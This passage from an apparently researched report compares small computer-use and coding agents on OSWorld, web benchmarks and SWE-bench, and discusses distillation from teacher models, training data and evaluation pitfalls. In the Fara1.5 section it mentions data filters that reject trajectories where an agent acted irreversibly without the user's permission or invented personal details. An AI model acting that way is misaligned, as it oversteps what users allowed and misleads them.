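| July 2025 | OpenCUA-A3B | 16 | 3 | 50 | 19.9% | |
| July 2025 | OpenCUA-32B | 32 | 32 | 100 | 34.8% | |
| September 2025 | DeepMiner-Mano-7B | 7 | 7 | 100 | 40.1% | 40% |
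| October 2025 | Ferret-UI Lite | 3 | 3 | 50 | 19.8% | |
| October 2025 | OpenCUA-72B | 72 | 72 | 100 | 45.0% | |
| January 2026 | EvoCUA-8B | 8 | 8 | 50 | 46.1% | |
| March 2026 | GUI-Owl-1.5 32B | 32 | 32 | 50 | 55.4% | |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 35 | 3 | 100 | 80.4% | 60% |

The sizes are the developers' rounded labels, and the full parameter count can be about a billion higher. The official board began in July 2025, when the corrected benchmark was released, so the first rows include models already some months old. Scores on the original OSWorld are not comparable, because the correction changed tasks and scoring scripts. The board does not mark which models anyone can download.

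Model size explains little of the variation in the early scores. The 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS-1.5 matched a 72-billion-parameter model from the previous generation. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model from Alibaba that reads images and text, scored only 5.0% without specialised agent training.

To train the models in *OPENCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded people doing 22,625 tasks on their own computers, averaging 18.6 steps per task. Training a model directly on the screenshots and actions gave a score of 4.4% on OSWorld. The team then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write out the reasoning behind each step, including comments on people's mistakes, and trained on that as well. Allowed 100 steps per task, the resulting models scored 26.6% at 7 billion parameters, 34.8% at 32 billion and 45.0% at 72 billion. Larger models scored higher, but these results don't isolate the effect of size,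 because the largest model also had more training data, including 8,000 sessions produced by o3 and Jedi.

It is uncertain which model of this size first passed 40%. DeepMiner-Mano-7B did so by 0.1 points in a single run, well within the standard error of about 2.6 points on 369 tasks. DART-GUI-7B, listed in January 2026, passed by 0.5 points. EvoCUA-8B, tested the same month, was the first to pass by a comfortable margin.

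AutoGLM-OS-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, had done as well five months earlier, scoring 47.3% in August 2025, but with more help. It could write code to control applications and read the accessibility tree, a text description of the controls on the screen. A September version that could still write code but did not use the tree scored 48.0%. This suggests that small models had stayed below 40% partly because working through a mouse and keyboard was difficult.

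The smallest released model to score at least 60% is Holo3-35B-A3B, from the French company H Company. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, had reached 63.3% in January 2026. Three months later, Holo3-35B-A3B scored 80.4% on the official test, above the human level of about 72% and slightly above the 77.8% that H Company reports in its *Holo3 35B A3B* model card. H Company's *Holo3* (2026) gives a score of 78.85% for a version with 122 billion parameters, so more than tripling the size seems to have made almost no difference.

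Like Holo3-35B-A3B, OpenCUA-A3B uses 3 billion parameters per token, but it scored 17.7% with the same step limit nine months earlier. Holo3's higher score could come from better training, its larger total size (35 billion parameters against 16 billion), or both, as with the two Qwen coding models of equal active size.

In June 2026, H Company's *Holo3.1* (2026) announced a new family of models with 0.8, 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. The 35-billion version scored 79.3% on AndroidWorld, which tests whole tasks on a simulated phone. The company gives one score for both the 4- and 9-billion versions, but reports it as 72% in the announcement and 71% on its own site. It gives no desktop score for the smaller models in its text, and none had an entry on the official leaderboard by 7 August, so the table leaves them out. The phone results make it likely that a 4-billion-parameter model can pass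 40% on the desktop too, but the two tests are different.

The announcement also reports that storing the 35-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter lowered its OSWorld score by about two points. The parameters then take up roughly 18 gigabytes, so a well-equipped laptop could run a desktop agent of this quality.

### Why a 3-billion-parameter model could click but not finish

Ferret-UI Lite is the clearest case of a small model with good grounding and poor task completion. Apple built it on an in-house 3-billion-parameter model. To find a target, it makes a first guess, crops the screenshot around that point, and guesses again on the enlarged part. A small model then has less of the screen to interpret at once. Yang and colleagues compare it with GUI-Owl-7B, an Alibaba model of more than twice the size:

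| Test | What it measures | Ferret-UI Lite (3 billion) | GUI-Owl-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-V2 | Clicking on ordinary screens | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Clicking in dense professional software | 53.3% | 54.9% |
| OSWorld-G | Clicking in desktop applications | 55.3% | 55.9% |
| OSWorld-Verified, 15 steps | Whole desktop tasks | 17.3% | 32.1% |

The two models click almost equally well, but the smaller one completes about half as many tasks. (The paper's abstract gives Ferret-UI Lite 61.2% on OSWorld-G, which would put it ahead on that test.) Ferret-UI Lite's scores on phone tests also fall as it has to do more on its own. On Android Control, it got 86.6% of steps right with a detailed instruction for each step and 68.9% when given only the goal. On AndroidWorld, where it had to carry out whole tasks, it completed 28.0% of them.

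Part of the drop comes from errors compounding over many steps. If a task takes 15 steps and any mistake makes it fail, an agent that gets 90% of steps right will finish 21% of tasks, while one that gets 95% right will finish 46%. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so this calculation overstates the effect, but it shows how a modest gain in reliability can double a task score. Noticing and correcting errors is also a separate skill that grounding tests don't measure.

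Wang and colleagues found the same split with larger models. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 46.5% on OSWorld-G, slightly above the 45.7% of their own OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B. On the official OSWorld-Verified leaderboard, which tests whole tasks, the 32-billion-parameter model without their training scored 3.9%, while their trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 23.1%. Wang and colleagues also looked at why an agent succeeded on a task in one run and failed in the next, and found lapses such as changing a browser setting and forgetting to click "Save".

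Training probably limited Ferret-UI Lite more than size did, although Yang and colleagues conclude that the model's size limits its performance on long tasks. Trained only on human-recorded phone sessions, the model scored 13.7% on AndroidWorld. Adding written reasoning raised the score to 19.6%, adding 17,000 synthetic sessions raised it to 25.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 28%. The score had doubled with no change in size, and it was still rising as the team added sessions. Eight months later, H Company reported a figure of about 72% for models that include one with 4 billion parameters. Each team tested its own models, but the difference between Ferret-UI Lite's 3 billion parameters and 4 billion is unlikely to account for a gap of more than 40 points.

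### How Fara-7B learned from a team of larger models

Microsoft trained Fara-7B, released in November 2025, on computer-use sessions generated by larger models instead of recorded by people (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, *Fara-7B*, 2025). People write code and text in public, but few record their clicks, and paying them to do so is slow and expensive.

A language model starts from a real web address and proposes a task for that page. For a page about a film, it might propose booking two tickets at a particular cinema in New York. About 28% of the training tasks came from this method. Another 67% came from an agent that explored random sites and refined each task as it learned what the site allowed. The agent's tasks were usually easier.

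Two agents then attempt the task together. The Orchestrator plans and gives instructions. The WebSurfer sees a screenshot with numbered elements and the page's accessibility tree, and carries out each action. After every action, the Orchestrator checks whether the action worked, whether the pair is repeating the same steps, and whether the task is finished. It also stops the session before anything that needs the user's consent, such as a payment. A third model can simulate the user's replies.

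Three language-model judges then decide whether to keep the session. The first checks that the actions and the final answer fit the task. The second writes a list of requirements, each worth points, and passes sessions that earn at least 80% of the points. The third checks the most relevant screenshots for evidence, which catches invented details such as a calorie count that appeared on no page. The judges agreed with human reviewers 83.3% of the time and accepted about one in six of the sessions that the reviewers considered failures, so some of Fara-7B's training examples were wrong.

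The team built training data for a single model from the surviving sessions, keeping only the WebSurfer's written reasoning and actions. It replaced each numbered element with the coordinates of its centre, so the model had to learn where to click from the image alone. Each step became a separate example, containing the last three screenshots and all earlier thoughts and actions. The WebSurfer's reasoning already reflected the Orchestrator's instructions, so a model trained to imitate it could learn to replan or stop without a second model. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1.8 million examples, including some for grounding and for refusing harmful requests, and used no reinforcement learning.

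The final training set had 145,603 sessions. Awadallah and colleagues estimate the cost at about a dollar per session, or 59 cents with a cheaper model doing the work. At a dollar each, the whole set would have cost about $146,000. The real figure could be lower, because the estimate is an average over 600 sessions of about 19 steps, whereas sessions in the training set averaged 6.9. Failed attempts would raise it. The judges passed only 3% of attempts to book flights, or 11% when a commercial service hosted the browser. Even so, the data cost very little by the standards of AI development. Running the trained model costs about 2.5 cents per task on the web benchmark WebVoyager, compared with 32 cents for an agent built on GPT-5.

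### Web tasks

WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web both use live sites and language-model judges. Microsoft measured the table's scores for UI-TARS and the Fara models, and the other developers measured their own.

| Date | Model | Parameters (billions) | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | Smallest yet past, on Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7 | 66.4% | 31.3% | 20% |
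| November 2025 | Fara-7B | 7 | 73.5% | 34.1% | |
| Early 2026 | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 8 | 78.1% | 48.6% | 40% |
| April 2026 | MolmoWeb-4B | 4 | 75.2% | 31.3% | 20% |
| April 2026 | MolmoWeb-8B | 8 | 78.2% | 35.3% | |
| Mid-2026 | Fara1.5-4B | 4 | 80.8% | 57.3% | 40% |
| Mid-2026 | Fara1.5-9B | 9 | 86.6% | 63.4% | 60% |
| Mid-2026 | Fara1.5-27B | 27 | 89.3% | 72.3% | |

All eight models pass 60% on WebVoyager, so it no longer separates them well. On Online-Mind2Web, Fara1.5-4B misses 60% by less than the standard error of about 3 points. To train it, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft (*Fara-1.5*, 2026) replaced the two-agent teacher with a single agent running on GPT-5.4, which raised the teacher's score from 67% to 83%. They also built six imitation websites, including an email service and a calendar, where an agent could safely send messages and the site's database showed whether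 it had succeeded. The student models started from Qwen3.5 instead of Qwen2.5-VL, so the gain over Fara-7B comes from a better base model, teacher and data combined.

Having 4 billion parameters did not guarantee a high score. In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) trained their models at the Allen Institute for AI on more than 100,000 synthetic sessions, mostly from an agent running on Google's Gemini, and over 30,000 human ones. MolmoWeb-4B trails Fara1.5-4B by 26 points on Online-Mind2Web, although the two came out within months of each other. That gap is larger than the 15 points gained by going from 4 to 27 billion parameters in the Fara1.5 family, whose three models were all trained on the same data.

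The improvement also looks smaller on less familiar tasks. Microsoft's WebTailBench has 609 tasks of kinds that other benchmarks tend to neglect, such as comparing prices between shops or applying for jobs. On its updated version, Fara1.5-4B reached a correct final state on 27.4% of tasks, compared with 24.1% for the 7-billion-parameter Fara-7B and 32.3% for Fara1.5-9B. By this measure, Microsoft matched its older agent with a model a little over half the size, a much smaller gain than the jump on Online-Mind2Web suggests.

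### Step limits, changing websites and lenient judges

Strong agents gain more from extra steps than weak ones. On the official desktop leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 42.9% with 15 steps to 62.9% with 100, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B rose only from 24.5% to 27.4%. OpenCUA-7B did slightly worse with 100 steps than with 50. Small models often waste extra steps by repeating actions or failing to detect an error, so comparisons with a short step limit favor them. Ferret-UI Lite was 14 points behind Claude Sonnet 4 with 15 steps and 24 points behind with 50. Among the desktop models that passed 40%, EvoCUA-8B had 50 steps and DeepMiner-Mano-7B had 100, so their scores are not strictly comparable.

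Tests on live websites change over time. For the Fara-7B evaluation, Awadallah and colleagues removed about 48 WebVoyager tasks that had become impossible and updated the dates in another 50, moving a Bali hotel task, for example, from January 2024 to January 2026. Sites also block automated visitors. The Fara-1.5 team sensibly reran blocked tasks through a different connection, but a team that doesn't do this will report lower scores for an equally good agent. Training can also overlap with the test. The MolmoWeb team gathered training sessions partly on sites from the evaluation benchmarks, so its models may have trained on the same pages.

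Automated judges can score agents too highly. Fara-7B scored 73.5% on WebVoyager with GPT-4o, the benchmark's usual judge, but 62% when the browser company Browserbase had people check its work on the same set of tasks. The other agents Browserbase checked also scored lower with human reviewers. The difference for Fara-7B is larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring rows in the web table.

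Together, these differences can change a score by more than a generation of progress does. OpenAI reported 87.0% on WebVoyager for its Operator agent. When Microsoft tested computer-use-preview, a closely related model that OpenAI offered to developers, it scored 70.9%. The corresponding figures on Online-Mind2Web were 58.3% and 42.9%. Revising a benchmark can also change the same model's score considerably. Fara-7B scored 38.4% on the original WebTailBench. After Microsoft revised the benchmark and its judge, the same model scored 48.8% for taking the right intermediate steps and 24.1% for reaching the right result.

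Scores from one team's tests are safer to compare. Microsoft tested Fara-7B and Fara1.5 on Online-Mind2Web with the same kind of judge and a 100-step limit, and averaged three runs. The 29-point gain from Fara-7B to Fara1.5-9B is too large to come from changes to a few websites. The web table leaves out MolmoWeb-8B's higher Online-Mind2Web score of 60.5%, which counts a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds.

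### Later than coding, but small from the start

Computer-use agents passed 40% and 60% roughly six to eight months later than coding agents, although the same score does not represent the same achievement on both benchmarks. A 32-billion-parameter coding agent passed 40% on SWE-bench Verified in spring 2025, and a 21-billion-parameter one passed 60% that August. On desktop tasks, open models of known size first achieved official scores above 40% in autumn 2025, and Holo3 passed 60% in April 2026.

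Data probably explains much of the lag between computer-use agents and coding agents. Coding teams could build practice tasks from the bug fixes and tests in public projects, while computer-use teams had to record or generate sessions and then find a way to judge them.

It is harder to say whether model size fell faster than in coding, because desktop agents hardly shrank at the lower thresholds. The first small models on the leaderboard to pass 20% and 40% already had 7 billion parameters, while the smallest coding model past 40% still had 21 billion in the autumn of 2025. On Online-Mind2Web, the smallest size past 40% halved from 8 to 4 billion within a few months, but that is a single drop, based on scores that two developers each measured themselves.

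The rise in each type of agent's scores at a similar model size gives a slightly better comparison. Web agents of 7 to 9 billion parameters gained 29 points on Online-Mind2Web in about half a year. Coding agents of 24 to 32 billion parameters gained 47 points on SWE-bench Verified in the year to December 2025. The two rates are similar, but the web agents gained only 8 points on WebTailBench.

UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OpenCUA-7B and Fara-7B were all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the Fara1.5 models were built on Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. As in coding, the recorded sizes, including the early start at 7 billion, may therefore reflect which base models were available as much as the minimum size the work requires.

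## Training experiments that hold the model or the data fixed

Several research teams have run experiments that change fewer things at once than a new model release does. In the three most successful coding experiments, agent training raised a fixed model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 15 to 25 points. Larger models still did better than smaller ones trained on the same data. Most of the gains depended on examples from a stronger model.

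### One 4-billion-parameter model before and after training

To make mini-coder, Olmedo had Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B attempt practice bugs from SWE-smith in a harness that offers only a command line. This produced 400,000 trajectories totaling about 5.5 billion tokens. He then fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on them and tested each with one attempt per problem and with 100 attempts.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Solved in one attempt (pass@1) | Solved at least once in 100 (pass@100) |
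|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B (teacher) | 30 | 33.2% | 67.4% |
| mini-coder-4b | 4 | 26.8% | 60.2% |
| mini-coder-1.7b | 1.7 | 18.6% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 4 | 4.0% | 25.1% |

The last row, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, is almost certainly mini-coder-4b before its training. Olmedo says that his models far outscore their base models over many attempts, and this is the only model in his results that could be a base model. However, he calls the base model "Qwen 3 4B Instruct", without the "2507" that marks the July 2025 version. He gives no untrained score for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so its gain is unknown.

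The scores over a hundred attempts suggest that training enabled the model to solve new problems. Pass@100 more than doubled from about 25%, a net gain of about 175 problems out of 500. It would have stayed near 25%, while pass@1 rose, if training had only made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. The trained model solved slightly more problems in one attempt than the untrained model did in a hundred.

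That still doesn't prove that the model learned to fix bugs it couldn't have worked out before. A hundred failed attempts don't rule out a small chance of success, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each try has only about a 10% chance of solving it within a hundred tries. A model may also work out a bug but fail to fix it because it can't use the tools.

In late 2024 Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench from 0% to 24% by repairing the harness, without training the model. He had found that small open-weight models were bad at copying. They got function names slightly wrong, received an error, and abandoned a sound approach. Matching each misspelt name to the nearest real function raised the score to 7%. Closing the tags that the model left open around its tool calls raised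 it to 14%, and further similar repairs raised it to 24%. GPT-4o scored about 25% in the harnesses of the time.

A model that scores near zero can therefore still have a good deal of skill. Some of mini-coder's gain probably came from seeing 400,000 examples of well-formed commands, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gain. According to Dettmers, the Qwen3 generation already made mostly correct tool calls, and what was lacking was now good training data rather than good harnesses.

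### Training on bugs that do not exist

Dettmers and his colleagues then worked on the data. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed for a small team with 32 graphics processors (GPUs) and no system for running tests at scale. A teacher model produces trajectories from any code project, even one without tests.

The teacher receives a working project and a prompt that mentions a type of bug, drawn from a list of 51, in connection with a randomly chosen function. Usually nobody has planted a bug there. The teacher explores the code anyway and finds something to change, such as a missing check, an inaccurate comment or a clumsy piece of structure. It then writes up its change as if it were a request from a developer. In a second attempt, the teacher starts again from the original code with only this description and tries to make the same change. The team measures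 how far the two edits agree:

overlap = lines of the first edit that reappear in the second ÷ lines in the first edit

If the second edit reproduces 12 of the first edit's 20 lines, the overlap is 0.6. This overlap score replaces the usual test of whether the code works. The procedure produced more than 200,000 trajectories from 121 projects.

Surprisingly, models trained on second attempts with no minimum overlap did about as well as models trained only on perfect matches, in experiments with up to 7,400 trajectories. Shen and colleagues conclude that the checking makes no difference. Their statistical test is too weak to support so firm a conclusion (p = 0.066, from a handful of runs), and they expect that verification may matter once a model has learned what it can from unchecked examples. Still, the results weaken the case for discarding every coding trajectory that fails its tests,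 as the Nanbeige and Qwen recipes do. A student model can learn how to search a project and turn a request into an edit even from an attempt that ends in the wrong edit.

The teacher's written reasoning mattered far more. Qwen3-32B scored 24.4% on SWE-bench Verified before this training. After training on 4,200 trajectories with the reasoning included, it scored 41.0%, but with the reasoning removed and only the tool calls left, it scored 23.0%. The OpenCUA team had found the same with recorded desktop sessions.

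### Where 25 points came from

SERA-32B, the strongest model from the project, scored 49.5% with a context limit of 32,000 tokens and 54.2% with 64,000. Shen and colleagues estimate that beating earlier models with fully open data and code takes 40 GPU-days, or about $2,000, and that matching Mistral AI's Devstral Small 2 costs $9,000. The two models scored about the same at 32,000 tokens, where Devstral Small 2 reached 50.0%, but Devstral Small 2 led by 5 points at 64,000. Mistral AI reported a score of 68.0% for its model using 256,000 tokens. SERA-32B was trained on nothing longer than 32,000 tokens.

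Because the team reused the same base model, its experiments show roughly where the gain came from. All scores below are for Qwen3-32B with the 32,000-token limit.

| Source of trajectories | Teacher | Number of trajectories | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 0 | 24.4% |
| SWE-smith | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4,776 | 25.3% |
| SERA | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4,776 | 30.0% |
| SERA | GLM-4.5-Air | 4,200 | 41.0% |
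| SERA | GLM-4.6 | 16,000 | 47.1% |
| SERA | GLM-4.6 | about 25,000 | 49.5% |

The largest gain, 11 points, came from replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the teacher with GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 110 billion parameters. The two teachers score about the same on the benchmark, so a teacher's own score is evidently a poor guide to how much a student can learn from it. Shen and colleagues think GLM-4.5-Air teaches better partly because its reasoning is longer and more detailed, which fits the result of removing the reasoning.

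The gains from adding data also shrank quickly. The first 4,200 trajectories, from GLM-4.5-Air, added about 17 points, and some 20,000 more from a stronger teacher added 8 or 9. Dettmers reports that 8-billion-parameter models could search a project almost as well as the best closed models after fine-tuning on only 500 examples of a single exercise, finding a function from a summary of what it does. Editing needed many more examples. If a few thousand examples are enough for most of the gain, much of the agent's ability must already be present in the base model.

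How the data is prepared can matter as much as where it comes from. Many trajectories were too long for the student model and had to be cut short at the end. The student scored 43.0% when trained on the 3,000 trajectories that lost the least, and 37.5% when trained on 3,000 chosen at random. That 5.5-point difference is well above the typical spread between runs, which was 1.2 points across 78 experimental settings with three runs each. Shen and colleagues advise readers to distrust any gain below 2 or 3 points that is based on three runs, and many published comparisons of coding agents are based on only one.

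### A small model that knows one project

A company may need an agent only for its own code, a narrower job than repairing any Python project. To imitate this case, Shen and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B for each of the three largest projects in SWE-bench Verified, using 8,000 trajectories generated from that project without the test problems.

| Project (number of test problems) | Specialised student, unfiltered data | Specialised student, best filter | GLM-4.5-Air, the teacher |
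|---|---|---|---|
| Django (231) | 49.9% | 52.2% | 51.2% |
| Sympy (75) | 46.7% | 51.1% | 48.9% |
| Sphinx (44) | 32.3% | 37.1% | 43.5% |

Ai2's release announcement, *Open Coding Agents*, says that the student can surpass a teacher more than three times its size on Django and Sympy, for $1,300. The evidence that it surpasses the teacher is thin. The team filtered out trajectories with long edits or long tool output, and the scores it highlights come from whichever setting did best on each project's own test problems. Without filtering, the student scored below the teacher on all three projects. Shen and colleagues give a low confidence rating to the claim that the student matches its teacher.

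They are more confident that specialised training beats general training, and the evidence for this is stronger. On Django, a model trained on 10,000 general trajectories scored 45.6%, between 4 and 7 points below the specialised versions. On Sympy, the advantage of specialised training was only about 2 points with the best filter and disappeared without a filter. So learning one project well can make up for some of a model's smaller size, at least where the project is large and its style consistent. An agent that works on one company's code may therefore need a smaller model than benchmark results suggest, though these experiments tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters.

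### The same web data at three sizes

Fara1.5 provides the cleanest test of size, because Awadallah and colleagues used the same data for all three models.

The data came from live websites and six imitations the team built. For live sites, a language model read a summary of what each site offered and proposed tasks that needed no login. To build an imitation site, the team recorded people using a comparable service and gave the recordings to a coding agent, which wrote a working copy with its own database. After three to five rounds of human review and correction by the agent, the copy behaved like the original.

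GPT-5.4, the teacher, attempted each task using the kinds of action that the student would later have. The team removed some of the teacher's shortcuts. For example, it could not write a complicated web address that jumps straight to a filtered page of results, because small models struggle to reproduce such addresses and learn nothing about clicking from them. As with Fara-7B, another model played the user and sometimes added another request after the task was done. On live sites, a safety check ended the session if answering the teacher's question might lead to making a real purchase, sending a real message or creating a real account.

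Each trajectory then had to pass three separate checks:

- **Correctness.** On live sites, a judge used a list of requirements with an 80% pass mark, as for Fara-7B. On imitation sites, when a task was meant to change something, the system compared the database before and after, and a judge confirmed that the intended entries had changed and no others. When a task asked for information, the judge compared the answer with a stored one.
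- **Efficiency.** A judge looked for loops and needless actions and rated the trajectory from 1 to 5. Only ratings of 4 and 5 passed, since a student that imitates a wandering teacher will wander too.
- **Deference to the user.** The third check covered moments when the agent should stop and ask, because an action was irreversible or because the user had left out something necessary. It rejected trajectories in which the agent went ahead without permission or made up personal details.

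Web trajectories from this process made up 60% of the final training data, and trajectories from imitation sites made up about 13%. The rest included form filling, grounding exercises and questions about images.

| Test | 4 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion | GPT-5.4 teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 57.3% | 63.4% | 72.3% | 83.4% |
| WebTailBench v1.5, correct final state | 27.4% | 32.3% | 40.2% | 57.4% |
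| ScreenSpot-V2, clicking | 92.3% | 94.0% | 94.4% | Not given |
| ScreenSpot-Pro, clicking without zoom | 55.3% | 58.0% | 58.6% | Not given |

Each doubling in model size added about 5 or 6 points on Online-Mind2Web and 4 or 5 on WebTailBench, with no sign of levelling off by 27 billion parameters. Going from 4 to 27 billion parameters added only 2 or 3 points on the two clicking tests. The extra parameters therefore helped mainly with completing tasks, which agrees with the results for Ferret-UI Lite, a model that was good at clicking but poor at completing tasks. The larger models also needed fewer steps on average, and every model's success rate fell as its attempts grew longer.

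Larger models also did better at coding. With the same training trajectories, mini-coder scored 8 points higher at 4 billion parameters than at 1.7 billion. In the SERA project, a student with 8 billion parameters scored 31.7%, and one with 32 billion scored 46.6% or 49.5%, depending on the teacher. No smaller student caught up with a larger one in any of these families. But the trained 8-billion-parameter student beat the 32-billion model without this training, which scored 24.4%, and mini-coder-1.7b beat the untrained 4-billion model by a wide margin. Training on good agent data improved scores more than doubling or quadrupling model size did, and developers who have such data still gain by using it to train a larger model.

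The Fara1.5 experiment holds only the last stage of training fixed. Alibaba had already trained the three base models, and training a 27-billion-parameter model takes nearly seven times the compute of training a 4-billion-parameter one on the same number of tokens. The larger model's 15-point advantage on Online-Mind2Web could come from its additional parameters, the extra compute used to train them, or both. The main results also leave out the Qwen3.5 models as they were before the last stage, so they don't show how much each size gained from the data.

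A smaller experiment by the same team does isolate the effect of the data. The researchers built copies of four real sites (Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub) and trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 with and without trajectories from the copies. Adding those trajectories raised the success rate on the live sites from 73.4% to 83.4%, though the comparison model also had less training data overall.

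### Learning without a teacher

A model can also improve through reinforcement learning on its own attempts, with rewards based only on tests. In *SkyRL-Agent*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B this way on 4,500 software tasks, which raised its SWE-bench Verified score from 24.4% to 39.4% without having it copy a stronger model.

With only a command line, the untrained model failed so often (in one example, 50 of 64 attempts) that it had few successes to learn from. The team gave it a search tool that uses the structure of code, and added hints when a tool call failed or the model was running out of steps. They removed the search tool for the final test, but the model had learned to search with ordinary commands and did about as well without it.

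Teachers seem to matter more for smaller models. At 8 billion parameters, Shen and colleagues list 9.4% for a model from the SkyRL project trained without a teacher and 31.7% for their own student, both built on Qwen3-8B. At 32 billion parameters, the advantage of having a teacher was 7 to 10 points. Different teams trained these models with different amounts of data, so the exact gaps are unreliable, but the pattern is plausible because smaller models succeed less often on their own and so gain more from a teacher's examples.

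Cao and colleagues' model also improved mainly at repairing software. Its gains on other agent tasks were small, although the researchers describe it as generalising effectively to them. Its score on an early version of Terminal-Bench rose from 13.75% to 16.25%, which is two more tasks out of 80. It rose from 15.8% to 17.0% on WebArena, a test of web tasks on self-contained sites, and from 18.1% to 19.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research by repeated searching.

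Their attempt to train a desktop agent went worse. They ran reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B with 32 tasks from OSWorld itself, giving the model a text description of the screen. The reward on the training tasks rose steadily, but accuracy on the validation tasks barely moved, so the model learned little that transferred to other tasks.

Cao and colleagues suggest that OSWorld is inherently difficult for a model of this kind, but the training set of only 32 tasks is a more likely cause. The team says it used so few because data was scarce. The model's size can't be the main reason, since EvoCUA-8B, with about the same number of parameters, later completed 46.1% of tasks in the official desktop test. The run is mostly useful for showing that a rising reward during training can't replace a test on new tasks.

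### Applications outside the training set

Small desktop agents may also have learned the benchmark's applications better than they have learned to use computers in general. OSWorld uses a short list of programs, including Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP, and developers often collect training data in those same programs. *SoftwareGym* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents write 182 new desktop applications in twelve categories, from photo editors to mail programs. Other agents tested the applications by mouse and keyboard and reported faults for repair. After up to three versions, the applications passed 91.5% of these tests on average.

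The team then trained Qwen3.5-9B on trajectories from the new applications, from OSWorld's applications, or from both. It tested each version on 244 OSWorld tasks and on 120 tasks in twelve of the new applications. The scores are pass@3, so they are comparable only with each other.

| Training data for Qwen3.5-9B | OSWorld tasks (pass@3) | New applications (pass@3) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41.4% | 25.8% |
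| OSWorld's applications | 61.5% | 33.3% |
| New applications | 57.0% | 40.0% |
| Both | 58.6% | 47.5% |

Training only on the invented applications raised the OSWorld score by nearly 16 points, compared with 20 points from training on OSWorld's own applications. Training on OSWorld's applications raised the score on the invented ones by only 7.5 points, or nine tasks out of 120, which could be partly chance. The model learned something general about using software from the invented applications, probably because they were varied.

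Existing small agents did much worse on the new applications than on OSWorld. EvoCUA-8B solved 56.6% of the OSWorld tasks but only 19.2% of the new ones. Qwen3.5-9B, with no further training, solved 25.8% of the new tasks. DART-GUI-7B fell from 50.4% to 12.5%, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 33.2% to 9.2%. Much larger models such as Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.5 scored about the same on both sets.

Part of the small agents' drop reflects harder tasks, not memorisation of OSWorld's programs. Qwen3-VL-32B, a general model for text and images, dropped just as far, from 44.3% to 10.8%, and a version with 235 billion parameters fell from 47.1% to 11.7%. The new tasks include distracting objects and items that the agent must leave alone, which weaker models of any kind may handle badly. Still, a high OSWorld score does not guarantee competence in unfamiliar software, because EvoCUA-8B led the untrained Qwen3.5-9B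 by 15 points on OSWorld but trailed it on the new applications.

### How much of the teacher's skill reaches the student

The table below compares distilled models with their teachers on the same test. The last column is the student's score divided by the teacher's. In the SERA rows, both scores use the 32,000-token limit.

| Student | Parameters (billions) | Teacher | Student's score | Teacher's score | Student as share of teacher |
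|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SWE-bench Verified** | | | | | |
| mini-coder-1.7b | 1.7 | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 18.6% | 33.2% | 56% |
| mini-coder-4b | 4 | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 26.8% | 33.2% | 81% |
| SERA-8B-GA | 8 | GLM-4.5-Air | 31.7% | 50.5% | 63% |
| SERA-8B | 8 | GLM-4.6 | 31.7% | 60.8% | 52% |
| SERA-32B-GA | 32 | GLM-4.5-Air | 46.6% | 50.5% | 92% |
| SERA-32B | 32 | GLM-4.6 | 49.5% | 60.8% | 81% |
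| **Online-Mind2Web** | | | | | |
| Fara1.5-4B | 4 | GPT-5.4 | 57.3% | 83.4% | 69% |
| Fara1.5-9B | 9 | GPT-5.4 | 63.4% | 83.4% | 76% |
| Fara1.5-27B | 27 | GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 83.4% | 87% |

No student beat its teacher on a whole benchmark. Awadallah and colleagues treat the teacher's score as an approximate ceiling for this kind of training, and Shen and colleagues take a similar view. Within each family, larger students came closer to the teacher's score. Students retained a smaller share of that score on harder tasks. On WebTailBench, the three Fara1.5 models reached 48%, 56% and 70% of the teacher's score for correct final states.

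In the SERA experiments, a stronger teacher helped only the larger student. GLM-4.6 scores 10 points higher than GLM-4.5-Air, but the 8-billion-parameter student did equally well with either as its teacher. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 3 points higher with GLM-4.6, but only when trained on a large number of trajectories. Beyond some point, then, a small model is limited by its own capacity or the amount of training rather than by its teacher's strength.

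In a single attempt, mini-coder's 1.7-billion-parameter student solved 56% as many problems as its teacher, but with a hundred attempts it solved 75% as many. For the 4-billion-parameter student, the figures are 81% and 89%. The small students could make most of the repairs that their teacher could, but less dependably, which is a serious weakness in an agent that gets one try. Olmedo points out that their occasional successes make them good candidates for reinforcement learning, because a model can learn from any problem that it solves at least occasionally.

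### Better base models or better agent training?

To separate the effect of newer base models from that of newer agent data, a team would need to train an old and a new base model on both old and new agent data. These studies ran only parts of that experiment. Jin and colleagues trained the same model on different data, and Awadallah and colleagues used the same data to train models of several sizes from one generation.

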